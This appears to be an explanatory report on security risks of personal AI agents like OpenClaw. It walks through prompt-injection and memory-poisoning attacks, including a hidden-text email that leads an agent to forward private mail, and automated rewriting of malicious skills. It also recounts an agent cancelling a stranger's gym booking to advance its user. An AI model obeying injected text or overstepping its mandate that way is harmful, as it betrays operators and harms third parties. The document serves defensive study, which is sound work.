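# The security of open-source personal AI agents

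## What a personal AI agent is and how OpenClaw works

A personal AI agent is a program that keeps running on a user's own computer or rented server, remembers earlier sessions, and acts for the user through tools and accounts. A large language model does the reasoning, and the software around it provides connections to chat apps, stored passwords and access keys, files that serve as memory, and a way to run commands. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, is the best-known agent of this kind and the one security researchers have examined most closely.

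An agent sends some of its output to software that carries it out, whereas a chatbot's output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, sets four conditions for an autonomous agent: it keeps its state from one interaction to the next, makes plans of several steps, calls outside tools to carry them out, and may act without a person approving each step. Tools and lasting memory distinguish agents from chatbots less clearly than they once did, because the big commercial chatbots now also search the web and keep notes about their users.

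A personal agent still stands apart in how much it can access and how many people can supply text that it reads. The operator (the person who installs and controls the agent) typically gives it credentials for mail, calendars and messaging. In the outline of its security program, OpenClaw distinguishes its agents from chatbots by their ability to run commands on the host machine, send messages through WhatsApp or Slack, read and write files, fetch any web address, and schedule tasks. The agent takes input from the operator's messages, other people's messages in group chats, emails, web pages and timers.

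The timers are why people describe these agents as "proactive". The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* explains that the software takes more kinds of input than a chat window and handles them all in the same loop; it does not start thinking on its own. A job scheduled for six in the morning starts a turn much as a message does, but there may be nobody watching.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that "Claw" is becoming the name for the whole category, following a short essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In August 2026, Willison also quoted an agent's report to its user, who was on the waiting list at an Australian gym. The agent had found that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved its user from fourth to third. The agent did this without any attacker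 involved, using the account and the ability to send requests that it had been given to pursue its goal.

### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw began as a much smaller project, a messaging relay, and the assistant grew on top of it. Willison traced the project's names through the history of its README, the file that introduces a code repository. On November 24, 2025, it was called Warelay and was a command-line relay for WhatsApp messages. By December 3 it had become CLAWDIS, a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and on December 19 the description changed to "Personal AI Assistant".

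The project took the name Clawdbot in early January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained about the trademark, and the project became Moltbot on January 27. Steinberger never came to like that name. The README changed to OpenClaw at 3:15 a.m. Central European Time on January 30, when it was still January 29 in the United States, which is probably why accounts differ on the date.

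Then it spread very fast. Li and colleagues report 60,000 new GitHub stars within four days of the last renaming, and 250,829 by March 3, enough to pass React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, as the most-starred software project on the site. They credit the familiar chat interface, which let people without programming skills use an agent, and a later wave of adoption in China. (Willison, writing at the time, found the growth remarkable given how much trouble the software was to set up.)

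On February 14, 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation would take over the project. The OpenClaw Foundation is now a US non-profit funded by donations, and OpenClaw lists more than thirty organizations as donors or partners, including Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Tencent. The code remains free under the permissive MIT license, and there is no paid edition.

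OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that it reworked installation, the browser interface, memory, skills, plugins, security and collaboration. The release had nearly 1,000 contributors, more than half of them first-timers, and followed almost seven weeks without a new version, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *OpenAI cuts off Cursor*. OpenClaw numbers its versions by year and month, so the official number of the release publicly called 2.0 is 2026.8.1.

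The newest regular version in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), a log that runs to November 11, is 2026.11.3, dated November 10. On the same day, the project published 2026.9.37, an "extended-stable" version for people who prefer September's software with fixes to November's new features. Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) shows 394,500 stars (bookmarks), 87,800 forks (copies of the code that others can modify) and 2,390 contributors in mid-November. The project gained about 80 stars a day that autumn, down from some 17,000 a day at its peak. None of these figures measures how many agents are running.

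### The path of one request

Suppose an operator is away from home and wants to know how full the disk on their home computer is. They send the question to their agent through Telegram on their phone. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides OpenClaw into seven interacting components, and the question passes through nearly all of them.

A message from the operator first arrives at a channel, OpenClaw's connection to one messaging service. The code for Telegram either checks Telegram's servers for new messages or receives a notification when one comes in. It then checks whether the sender is on an allowlist, a list of permitted senders. If so, it determines the session key, which ties the message to a particular conversation, and places the message in a queue.

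By default, a stranger who messages the agent on Telegram or most other chat channels receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. The stranger can talk to the agent only if the operator approves the code. Groups have allowlists too, and usually someone must mention the agent before it responds. A few workplace channels, however, trust every member of the workspace. Suwansathit and colleagues count 15 supported messaging platforms, each with its own software for identifying senders.

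The queue is part of the gateway, OpenClaw's central process. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway as a single long-running program that manages all the messaging connections on a machine. It also holds the configuration and credentials, and passes messages between the chat apps, the model and the computer. The gateway has to be running whenever a message might arrive, so freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* recommends a small rented server or an old desktop for regular use.

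The operator's other controls, such as the browser dashboard and the command line, also connect to the gateway, as do "nodes", which are phones or other computers that give the agent access to a camera, a screen or a location. On a normal installation, the gateway listens only on the loopback address, so only programs on the same machine can connect. The ready-made container images listen more widely by default. An exposed instance is an installation that someone can reach from the public internet, even if they can't do anything with it. New devices need the operator's approval before they can connect, although the gateway can automatically approve a program on its own machine.

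A language model retains nothing between calls, so OpenClaw's agent runtime, the component that manages the exchange with the model, rebuilds the context every time. It combines a file of standing instructions, the instructions from any loaded skills, and the conversation so far, then adds the new question at the end. A skill is a shareable folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular task. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions, with the same standing as the operator. Many skills come from strangers through ClawHub, the project's public registry.

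All the agent's information about its operator's wishes has to fit into this assembled text, and some of it can be lost even when nobody is attacking the agent. In February 2026 Willison quoted Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user who had told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing older text with something shorter, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting emails. Yue sent it several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer.

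In the disk example, the runtime sends a short context to the model provider, which is usually a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though an operator can also run a model locally. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it, in this case the command that reports free disk space. The model has no access to the disk. It only produces text in an agreed format, and the command runs only if the software that receives the text executes it.

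The runtime handles simple tools itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. To run a command on the machine, it sends the request back through the gateway to a local execution process. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, this process compares the text of the command with an allowlist, checks whether the operator has approved it, and then runs it. The command runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can access, if the operator has set one up. Otherwise it runs directly on the computer, with full access to files and other programs.

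The project's own pages disagree about which of these happens on a fresh installation. The outline of the security program describes a strict default, in which OpenClaw refuses any command that is not on the allowlist and asks the operator. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, which is newer, describes a permissive default, in which sandboxing is off and commands run on the gateway's machine without prompts. The OpenClaw README from August 2026 also describes tools as running on the host unless the operator configures a sandbox, so the permissive version is very likely the accurate one. With those defaults, the allowlist and approval phases let the disk command through.

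OpenClaw adds the command's output to the context and runs the model again. The model could call a second tool, perhaps to find the largest folders, but here the output is enough, so it writes a one-sentence reply. The reply goes back through the gateway and the Telegram code to the operator's phone.

In the simplest installation, most of the seven components are parts of one program and are not isolated from each other. FreeAcademy's *Understanding the Gateway* describes a single process that handles the channels, session state, model calls, tools and memory. Plugins, which add features in code, also run inside that process without their own sandbox. Commands run in a sandbox or on another machine only if an operator sets that up.

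### Other agents of the same kind

Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw and found that their changes mostly concern security, how the agent carries out its work, and where it runs. The better-known derivatives fit this pattern.

NanoClaw is a small alternative that runs everything in containers, a common kind of sandbox, by default. Karpathy, who was wary of running OpenClaw, liked that NanoClaw's core was only about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to read. ZeroClaw is a single Rust program with built-in sandboxing, according to OpenAlternative's directory entry *ZeroClaw*. The directory's *IronClaw* entry describes agents that run in hardware-protected areas of a cloud provider's machines, with credentials encrypted and hidden from the model. To get that protection, IronClaw operators give up running the agent on their own computer.

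Several companies have built products around OpenClaw. NVIDIA's NemoClaw adds a sandbox that the operating system's kernel enforces. Tencent's QClaw is one of several Chinese services that package the agent for local users. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on OpenClaw.

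The main open-source rival in late 2026 is Hermes Agent, from the venture-funded company Nous Research. A social media post that Trendshift collected at the end of October put it at about 254,000 stars. Hermes's security policy treats the operating system as the only real barrier against a model that has turned hostile. OpenClaw's maintainers have published a long comparison arguing for a different design, which separates a trusted gateway from untrusted execution. They acknowledge that this separation exists only where an operator has configured it. Hermes can also run its commands in a separate environment. The default installations of the two differ much less in this respect than the comparison of designs suggests.

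### Terms for flaws and fixes

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different permissions and should be checked. The disk question crossed at least three. Anyone on Telegram can write to the agent's account, so the channel has to check the sender. Any program on the machine can try to connect to the gateway, so the gateway has to check the connection. The third boundary, between the model's output and the computer, is the strangest because the output depends on everything in the model's context. A web page or an email from a stranger in that context may contain instructions that the model then follows, an attack called prompt injection.

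OpenClaw's maintainers also use the term more narrowly. They assume that each gateway has one trust boundary, with either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other inside it. They warn that a shared gateway does not protect mutually hostile users from each other, so such users need separate gateways with separate credentials. When someone reports a flaw, an action that looks alarming may therefore count as permitted if the person behind it was already inside the boundary.

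Remote code execution means that an attacker can remotely run commands of their choice on someone else's computer. This is one of the worst flaws in most software, since a photo viewer or a web server should not run a stranger's commands. But operators install a personal agent so that it will run commands they send remotely. An attack therefore differs from normal use in who chose the command, and the log of a successful attack can look much like a log of routine work.

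When maintainers confirm a flaw, they usually publish a security advisory, a notice that describes the problem, the affected versions and the fix. GitHub gives each advisory an identifier beginning with GHSA. A flaw may also get a CVE, an identifier from a public catalogue that covers all kinds of software. CVSS is a score from 0 to 10 for severity. The score is higher if an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, needs no account or help from the victim, and can read, change or disable a lot. Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. Li and colleagues give a score of 8.8 for CVE-2026-25253, an OpenClaw flaw that let a malicious web page hijack a connection to the gateway.

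Counts of these records are a poor measure of how safe a program is, because a long list can result from bad code, many people looking for flaws, or maintainers who record every flaw. For April 2026, Li and colleagues cite public trackers with more than 100 OpenClaw advisories and more than 10 CVEs, while Suwansathit and colleagues worked from 470 advisories filed by the middle of that month. On August 27, the project's own list had 647 advisories. Hermes Agent's list was empty that day, although outside organizations had published CVEs for it.

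## How content the agent reads can take control of it

An attacker can take control of a personal agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in the text its model reads. The attack doesn't require a bug in the agent's code, and personal agents often read text written by strangers. In a direct injection, the attacker sends the instructions to the agent, for instance in a group chat where it answers messages. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them in an email, a web page or a document and waits for the agent to fetch it.

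OpenClaw's pairing codes and allowlists help against direct injection by keeping most strangers from talking to the agent. They do little about indirect injection, because an operator can't list everyone who might write something the agent will read. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an indirect attack requires the attacker to control content that the agent is likely to take in. If the agent reads its operator's inbox, the attacker needs only the operator's email address to do this.

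### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In the context that OpenClaw's runtime assembles, markers show where each part begins. Developers train models to give the operator's words priority over words in a tool result. This training produces a strong tendency, but the markers are also tokens, and any token in the context can affect the output. This is necessary, because a model couldn't summarize an email if the email's text didn't affect its output.

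Database software has a good solution to a similar problem. A website can send the database a fixed command and a customer's name separately, and the database will not execute the name, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no such separate input for data.

Operators often want an agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote, so a cleaner format would not solve the problem. For example, "Install this program using the guide on its website" means doing what a web page says, and "Deal with the email from the school" means doing what the school asks, within reason. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on what the operator meant, and the model has to infer that from the same context the attacker is writing into.

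Attackers can also forge the markers. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) describes injections that imitate the structure of a chat, so that the model may treat part of a web page as if the user had written it. A common countermeasure is to put special delimiters around every tool result and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) tested this defense on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in simulated workplaces. Automated attacks completed 69.7% of the malicious tasks with no defense and 67.6% with the delimiters.

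OpenClaw's own code has sometimes made the confusion worse. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four advisories about outside text that reached the context by an unexpected route. In one of them, OpenClaw put information about a Slack channel into the system prompt, the part of the context that carries the most authority. The other three involved log headers, the names of linked resources, and file paths. The developers had thought of all these as information and had not considered that someone might write a channel description that looked like an order.

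Developers can patch such routes one at a time. Only 11 of the 470 advisories in that study concern the context window, but this small share is a poor guide to how often injection works. When an operator asks an agent to read an email, the email's text is supposed to enter the context, so there is no bug to report.

### One email, with and without tools

Suppose an operator has asked their agent to summarize new mail every morning, and has given it tools to search the mailbox and send messages. An attacker sends an email that looks like a routine invoice question. Below the question, the attacker has hidden a paragraph for the model in white text on a white background. In it, the attacker claims that answering the question requires the latest message from the operator's accountant, and asks the model to send a copy to a certain address.

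1. The email arrives like any other. OpenClaw's allowlists don't apply, because the attacker is writing to the operator and not to the agent.
2. The morning job starts a turn, and the agent calls its mail tool. The tool returns the text of the email, white paragraph included, and the runtime adds it to the context.
3. If the injection works, the model's next output is a tool call that searches for the accountant's message. The runtime runs the search and adds the result, so the context now contains private data as well as the attacker's request for it.
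4. The model issues another tool call, which sends the accountant's message to the attacker. The mail provider accepts it, since the agent is logged in to the operator's account.
5. The model writes its summary, and the operator learns over breakfast that someone had a question about an invoice.

The attack can fail at the third step, and usually does if the injection is crude and the model is good. If it gets past that step, the software has no obvious basis for blocking it, because each tool call uses a tool the operator has allowed, with valid arguments. The operator might notice the extra message in the sent folder, unless another tool call has deleted it.

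The attack above depends on three conditions that Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) applies the idea to OpenClaw, which has all three in a normal installation. Removing any one of them would stop the attack but would also make the agent much less useful.

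Now suppose the operator pastes the same email into a chatbot that has no tools. The white paragraph comes along with the rest of the text, enters the context just as before, and may distort the answer. But there is no mailbox search, so the only private data in the context is what the person pasted, and there is no tool that sends anything. Steps 3 and 4 are gone. The worst likely result is a misleading reply, perhaps one that recommends forwarding the accountant's message, and the person reading it can decide not to. (The chatbot really does have to lack tools. If the chat app automatically loads images from links in the model's replies, an attacker may be able to get data out through the link.)

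### What persists after the email is gone

In the example, the attack was over within one turn. An agent with long-term memory is also vulnerable to memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets text into the agent's stored notes so that the text affects later sessions.

The attacker might word the white paragraph as a preference, stating that the operator likes copies of all invoices to go to a certain bookkeeping address. The agent saves this in its memory file. No data leaves the machine that day, so a monitor on outgoing traffic detects nothing. Three weeks later, the operator asks the agent to file an invoice, the runtime loads the memory file, and the agent sends a copy to the attacker. By then, the operator may have deleted the original email.

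Stored text can also gain trust it didn't have at its source, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. The company says OpenClaw's memory kept web pages, the operator's commands and the output of skills in the same form, with no expiry date and no record of how far to trust each one. Once stored, a sentence from a stranger's email became one of the agent's notes about its operator. Palo Alto Networks also warns that attackers could split an instruction into fragments that look harmless separately and combine only later. Its analysis was not based on an experiment and covered OpenClaw when the software was about two months old. OpenClaw has since reworked its memory.

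Zhang and colleagues tested memory poisoning on Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. Planting a malicious memory was one of their ten attack goals, and both their method, VeriGrey, and the simpler method they compared it with achieved it. However, Jin and colleagues note that memory poisoning works only if the agent shares stored state between sessions, isolates sessions badly, or returns later to a context that the attacker has already affected. An agent that started every job with an empty memory would be immune, but it would have to relearn its operator's habits each time.

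Scheduled tasks can run with no one watching to stop an attack. In the example, an operator watching the agent might have noticed the strange search for an accountant's messages and stopped it, but the job ran before the operator was up. An attacker may also try to create a scheduled task so that the agent's machine keeps fetching new commands. The Gemini CLI experiment tested this too, and neither method succeeded, because no injection led the agent to install the scheduling program it first needed. In one run, however, the agent downloaded the attacker's program and ran it once.

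The agent's credentials are a third reason why persistence matters. The attacker in the example didn't need the mail password because the agent already had access to the account. People log out of websites, and many sites end idle sessions, but an always-on agent must stay connected to its accounts to be useful, so an injection can use them at any hour. If the attacker copies an access key, it may keep working until someone revokes it, even after the operator has removed the agent. Encryption doesn't protect messages from a hijacked agent either, since the agent needs the decrypted messages to do its job.

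### Context manipulation as a stage of an intrusion

Security analysts usually describe an intrusion as a chain of stages, often using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University adapt this chain to personal agents. They take five stages from ATT&CK: initial access, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. They add a new stage, context manipulation, between initial access and execution. In this stage, the attacker changes the text that the model reasons from so that the agent makes tool calls the operator never wanted. The attacker doesn't have to run any code or break any access rule to do this.

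The email example fits the scheme well. The email's arrival is initial access. Context manipulation happens when its text enters the context and changes the next output. Execution begins with the mailbox search, and the forwarded message is the impact. The attack skips credential access and privilege escalation because the operator had already given the agent everything the attacker needed.

Treating injection as a separate stage is useful mainly because it shows where the usual defenses act too late. A command allowlist checks the tool call, after the injection has already manipulated the model. Suwansathit and colleagues contrast this with a flaw in the allowlist, which lets a forbidden command through. An injection can succeed even when the allowlist works perfectly, because the resulting tool call is permitted.

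This stage works much like phishing, in which an attacker who lacks permission to do something persuades an employee who has it, so their claim that it has no counterpart in ordinary intrusions seems too strong. Unlike an employee, though, the agent may read thousands of messages with nobody watching, and an attacker can practice on a copy of the same model.

Their further claim that the runtime has no basis for telling the attacker's tool calls from the operator's holds for a check that looks at each call alone. A check that also uses the operator's request can do better. Zhang and colleagues tested a "tool filter", in which the model lists the tools a task will need before it reads any outside content, and the software blocks all the others. With GPT-4.1, this cut VeriGrey's success rate from 69.7% to 17.4%. Without an attack, the agent completed 81.7% of its tasks with the filter and 85.0%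 without it. In the email example, a filter would probably have blocked the forwarding, since a summary doesn't require sending mail. But if the operator had asked the agent to answer the mail, the filter would have allowed the sending tool.

An agent's context can also go wrong without an attacker. In February 2026, the software lost an instruction from Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, and the agent started deleting Yue's email. This differs from an injection, which adds an instruction the operator never gave.

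The two kinds of failure need different fixes. After an injection, the operator should replace the credentials the agent could reach and search its memory for planted text. Neither step would have helped Yue, and a filter for malicious text would have found nothing. But if software outside the model had required approval for every deletion, it would have prevented the error and would also have stopped an attacker trying to delete the mail.

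### What the attack experiments measured

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) reports the largest set of tests on OpenClaw and its relatives, with 205 test cases in 13 categories, most of them named after stages in ATT&CK. Wang, Gao and colleagues ran the tests on OpenClaw with two models and on five Chinese products based on it. The last column below leaves out the 43 tests in the "reconnaissance" and "discovery" categories.

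| Agent | Provider | Model | Successful attacks, of 205 | Without reconnaissance and discovery, of 162 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Tencent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55.1%) | 75 (46.3%) |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | GLM-4.6V | 102 (49.8%) | 67 (41.4%) |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41.0%) | 50 (30.9%) |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Not given | 61 (29.8%) | 32 (19.8%) |
| OpenClaw | Open source | Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24.4%) | 24 (14.8%) |
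| OpenClaw | Open source | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (19.5%) | 14 (8.6%) |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Not given | 33 (16.1%) | 12 (7.4%) |

The 55% for QClaw in the first line covers direct requests as well as injections. Wang, Gao and colleagues don't publish a count of each, but most of their examples are direct requests, in which someone who can already message the agent asks it to search the command history for passwords, for example, or to delete log files. A few are injections. In one KimiClaw test, the attacker asks for a code review, and comments in the code contain instructions that divert the agent. The successful attacks on ArkClaw include injections through the content of files.

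The numbers therefore mostly measure what an agent will do for the person giving it orders. They are also relevant to injection, because an attacker who gets past the third step of the email example still needs the agent to carry out the harmful actions. But they are of little use for estimating how often an email would get that far.

Many of the successes also look like ordinary computer maintenance. The reconnaissance tests, for example, include commands that list a machine's network connections, which operators routinely request. Leaving out the categories that resemble maintenance lowers every score, and OpenClaw's with GPT-5.4 mini falls by more than half, but the agents' ranking stays the same. QClaw still does badly, carrying out 12 of the 14 tests that sought credentials and 12 of the 15 that sent data out.

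The most informative comparison is between two agents running the same model, Kimi K2.5. OpenClaw carried out 50 of the tests and KimiClaw 84. Of the 12 tests that involved spreading to other machines, OpenClaw carried out one and KimiClaw eight. KimiClaw carried out more even though its web interface blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the software around the model, which seems likely, although differences between the machines might explain some of it.

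Changing the model while keeping OpenClaw had a smaller effect overall, but a clear one on some tests. GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 credential tests, while Kimi K2.5 carried out four of them. The evaluation's conclusion that agents are riskier than the same models on their own is plausible, but its tables have no results for models alone.

VeriGrey, an automated testing tool, gives more direct evidence on injection. It is based on fuzzing, in which testers repeatedly alter a program's input and watch for dangerous behavior. VeriGrey uses a language model to rewrite an injection, runs the agent on it, and records which tools the agent calls and in what order. If the sequence is new, VeriGrey keeps that version and alters it further. The rewriting follows a strategy that Zhang and colleagues call context bridging, which presents the malicious action as a necessary part of the operator's task.

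The first test of VeriGrey used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Against GPT-4.1, VeriGrey completed 70.7% of the malicious tasks, compared with 37.7% for a method that rewrote injections without context bridging or any record of tool calls. Removing only the context bridging lowered VeriGrey's figure to 44.0%, so a false but relevant reason for the malicious task seems to matter a great deal.

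For the OpenClaw case study, the researchers collected 74 skills from ClawHub that security scanners had flagged, and chose ten whose harmful behavior they could detect automatically. With each of the three models tested, only one of the ten original skills led OpenClaw to do anything malicious. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills, using up to 20 runs of the agent for each. The rewritten versions of all ten worked with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

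The changes were simple. One original skill listed a malicious package as a requirement, and OpenClaw reported that the package was missing and stopped. VeriGrey made installing the package the first step of using the skill, and OpenClaw went ahead with it. Another successful version included an invented example of the package in use. A third added a remark that the tool needed no manual intervention. OpenClaw's output identified this third version as a likely attack, but the agent kept running commands and eventually ran the attacker's.

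These numbers are small, and a "success" means that at least one version worked within 20 runs. An injection in an email might also succeed less often, because emails lack the trusted status of skills. But attackers can try many versions too. OpenClaw is free, so anyone can install a private copy, adjust an injection until it works, and send the victim only the final version.

Closed commercial products may be vulnerable too, despite their formal reviews. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests that their team at IBM Research carried out on proprietary systems in 2025. (A penetration test is an attack that the system's owner has agreed to.) One system was an assistant that suggests fixes for bug reports on GitHub. A repository's owner starts the assistant by tagging a report, and the assistant's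 developers regarded the tag as consent to whatever it then did.

The testers hid instructions in a bug report by putting them in a link with no visible text. The page showed a blank space, but the assistant received the raw text. It ran approved commands in a way that let the testers run any command. They then gained remote control of the machine hosting the assistant and could reach stored copies of other repositories. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. Failed injections also helped the testers, because the assistant's replies were detailed enough for an attacker to practice on their own repository.

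The second system was a platform on which customers build agents. The attacker was a legitimate customer, so this was not an indirect injection. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it. The platform also had a debugging page where customers could run their own code without involving a model, so a better model would not have fixed this weakness.

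Two systems are too few to show how common such flaws are, but they show that the problem isn't limited to OpenClaw or to software written hastily by volunteers. Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's February 2026 code. They found many layers of access control and one weakness they consider inherent in the design. Without a sandbox, the agent can edit OpenClaw's own files, so an injection could in theory make the agent switch off its own protections. They inferred this from the design and did not carry out the attack.

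### How far better models help

Better models stop many attacks. The malicious skills that people had written by hand failed nine times out of ten. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report on the model's abilities and safety that its developer published with it in February 2026), reports that none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment.

The same card reports much higher attack success rates for a graphical interface, where the model works with windows and buttons. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The lower measured rate suggests that repeated attacks kept failing in some test situations but succeeded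 quickly in others.

Opus 4.6 is also one of the models in the VeriGrey study, where nine of the ten rewritten skills worked. It had a perfect record in another setting but failed almost completely against these attacks, which were adapted to the task. A model's injection rate depends on the setting and the attack, so an operator who connects an agent to email, a browser and ClawHub is exposed to whichever of these is weakest.

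Later models have also had uneven results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on tests of safety in coding and computer use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat, and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. The higher rates are more relevant to personal agents, which get most of their untrusted text through tools.

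In September 2026 both companies released stronger models with new protections, some of which address a different problem, requests that are harmful whoever makes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agent settings, such as fraud and planning violence, more safely than its predecessor. A request to forward a message from an accountant, by contrast, is ordinary, and becomes an attack only when it comes from content the agent reads rather than from the user.

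None of the injection rates above were measured on Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better, but even a clean test result would leave some doubt. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9, OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The note is about the company's alignment tests, but the point applies at least as well to injection, because the attacker chooses the setting.

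The number of targets also matters. Suppose a future model follows the instructions in only one malicious email in a thousand. An attacker who emails 100,000 agents that use this model can expect to get into about 100 mailboxes at almost no cost, and can try again the next day with different wording.

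## Flaws in the gateway and the messaging connections

The vulnerabilities the OpenClaw project has published are mostly mistakes in its code, unlike prompt injection, which works without any such mistake. The majority seem to be access-control errors, in which software acts on a request without properly checking who sent it or what that person is allowed to do. Websites have had such errors for decades, but the consequences are larger in a personal agent, because anyone who gets past the checks can give orders to a program that reads the operator's mail and runs commands on the operator's computer.

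### What the 470 advisories are about

Suwansathit and colleagues collected OpenClaw's 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026, and assigned each to one of ten "attack surfaces", the places where an attacker can interact with the system. They also marked the stages of an intrusion at which an attacker could use each surface. For some flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix to see what the developers had assumed.

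| Part of OpenClaw | What happens there | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Programs and devices connect and get permissions | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | Messages arrive from chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | OpenClaw decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | The model's tool calls turn into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | The sandbox confines commands | 39 | 8.3% |
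| Plugins and skills | Operators install add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | The model reads its assembled text | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | Commands reach files and the network | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | OpenClaw exchanges text with the model | 2 | 0.4% |
| Links between agents | Agents send each other messages | 1 | 0.2% |

The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. An attacker who controls the gateway can reach most other parts of OpenClaw.

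The study doesn't count access-control errors separately, but 317 of the advisories, or two thirds, concern the first three parts in the table, whose main job is to decide who may do what. Most of the 35 channel advisories from February that were examined more closely also involved access control. In thirteen, the wrong person could get past an allowlist, and in ten, the software didn't verify that messages came from the chat service. The other twelve involved leaked credentials or unsafe content passed to the agent. GitLab's public database, which reproduces many of the advisories, also lists many flaws of other types, such as oversized downloads that exhaust the computer's memory.

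The order changed as the sample grew. In an earlier set of 190 advisories, the command policy had the most, with 46, ahead of the gateway with 40 and the channels with 35. Several advisories can also cover the same mistake repeated in different places.

The 11 advisories about the model's context understate the risk of injection, which often involves no bug to report. An injection usually leads to an advisory only if some check in the software should have stopped the result, and the advisory then describes that check. In April, for example, GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) reported that an injected model could change settings reserved for the operator, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's authentication, and classified this as a bypass of the guard between model and operator. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a similar flaw in May, which it rates as high severity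 because OpenClaw's security model does not treat the model as trusted. Both were published too late to be included in the study, but a count by component could easily put such flaws under the gateway or the tools instead of the model's context.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) summarizes a test with 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default defenses stopped attacks 17% of the time on average. Indirect injection was one of the two hardest kinds of attack to stop. The paper also cites an experiment on a live installation in which attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time at first and 64% to 74% after the researchers had poisoned the agent's stored capabilities, identity or knowledge.

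### Who is connecting

A program controls the agent by connecting to the gateway over a WebSocket, which stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The gateway should establish where the connection comes from and which device is making it, check a password or a token (a long random string), and then decide what the connection may do. Researchers have found flaws at each of these steps.

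One flaw came from the order of the gateway's checks. The gateway required devices to identify themselves unless the connection supplied a token. According to GCVE's *GHSA-RV39-79C4-7459* (2026), it waived this requirement before checking whether the token was valid, so any text in that field was enough. The flaw mattered when an attacker could reach the gateway and Tailscale, a private-network service, could authorize the connection without a valid token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) lists the fix in version 2026.2.2.

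The gateway normally listens only on the loopback address, and OpenClaw's developers relaxed several checks for local connections. They did not account for the web browser, which runs on the operator's machine and executes code from every site the operator visits. For ordinary web requests, the browser's same-origin policy stops a page on one site from reading another site's replies, but the policy does not block WebSocket connections. The browser only adds a header naming the page's origin (the site it came from), and the receiving program has to refuse connections from untrusted origins.

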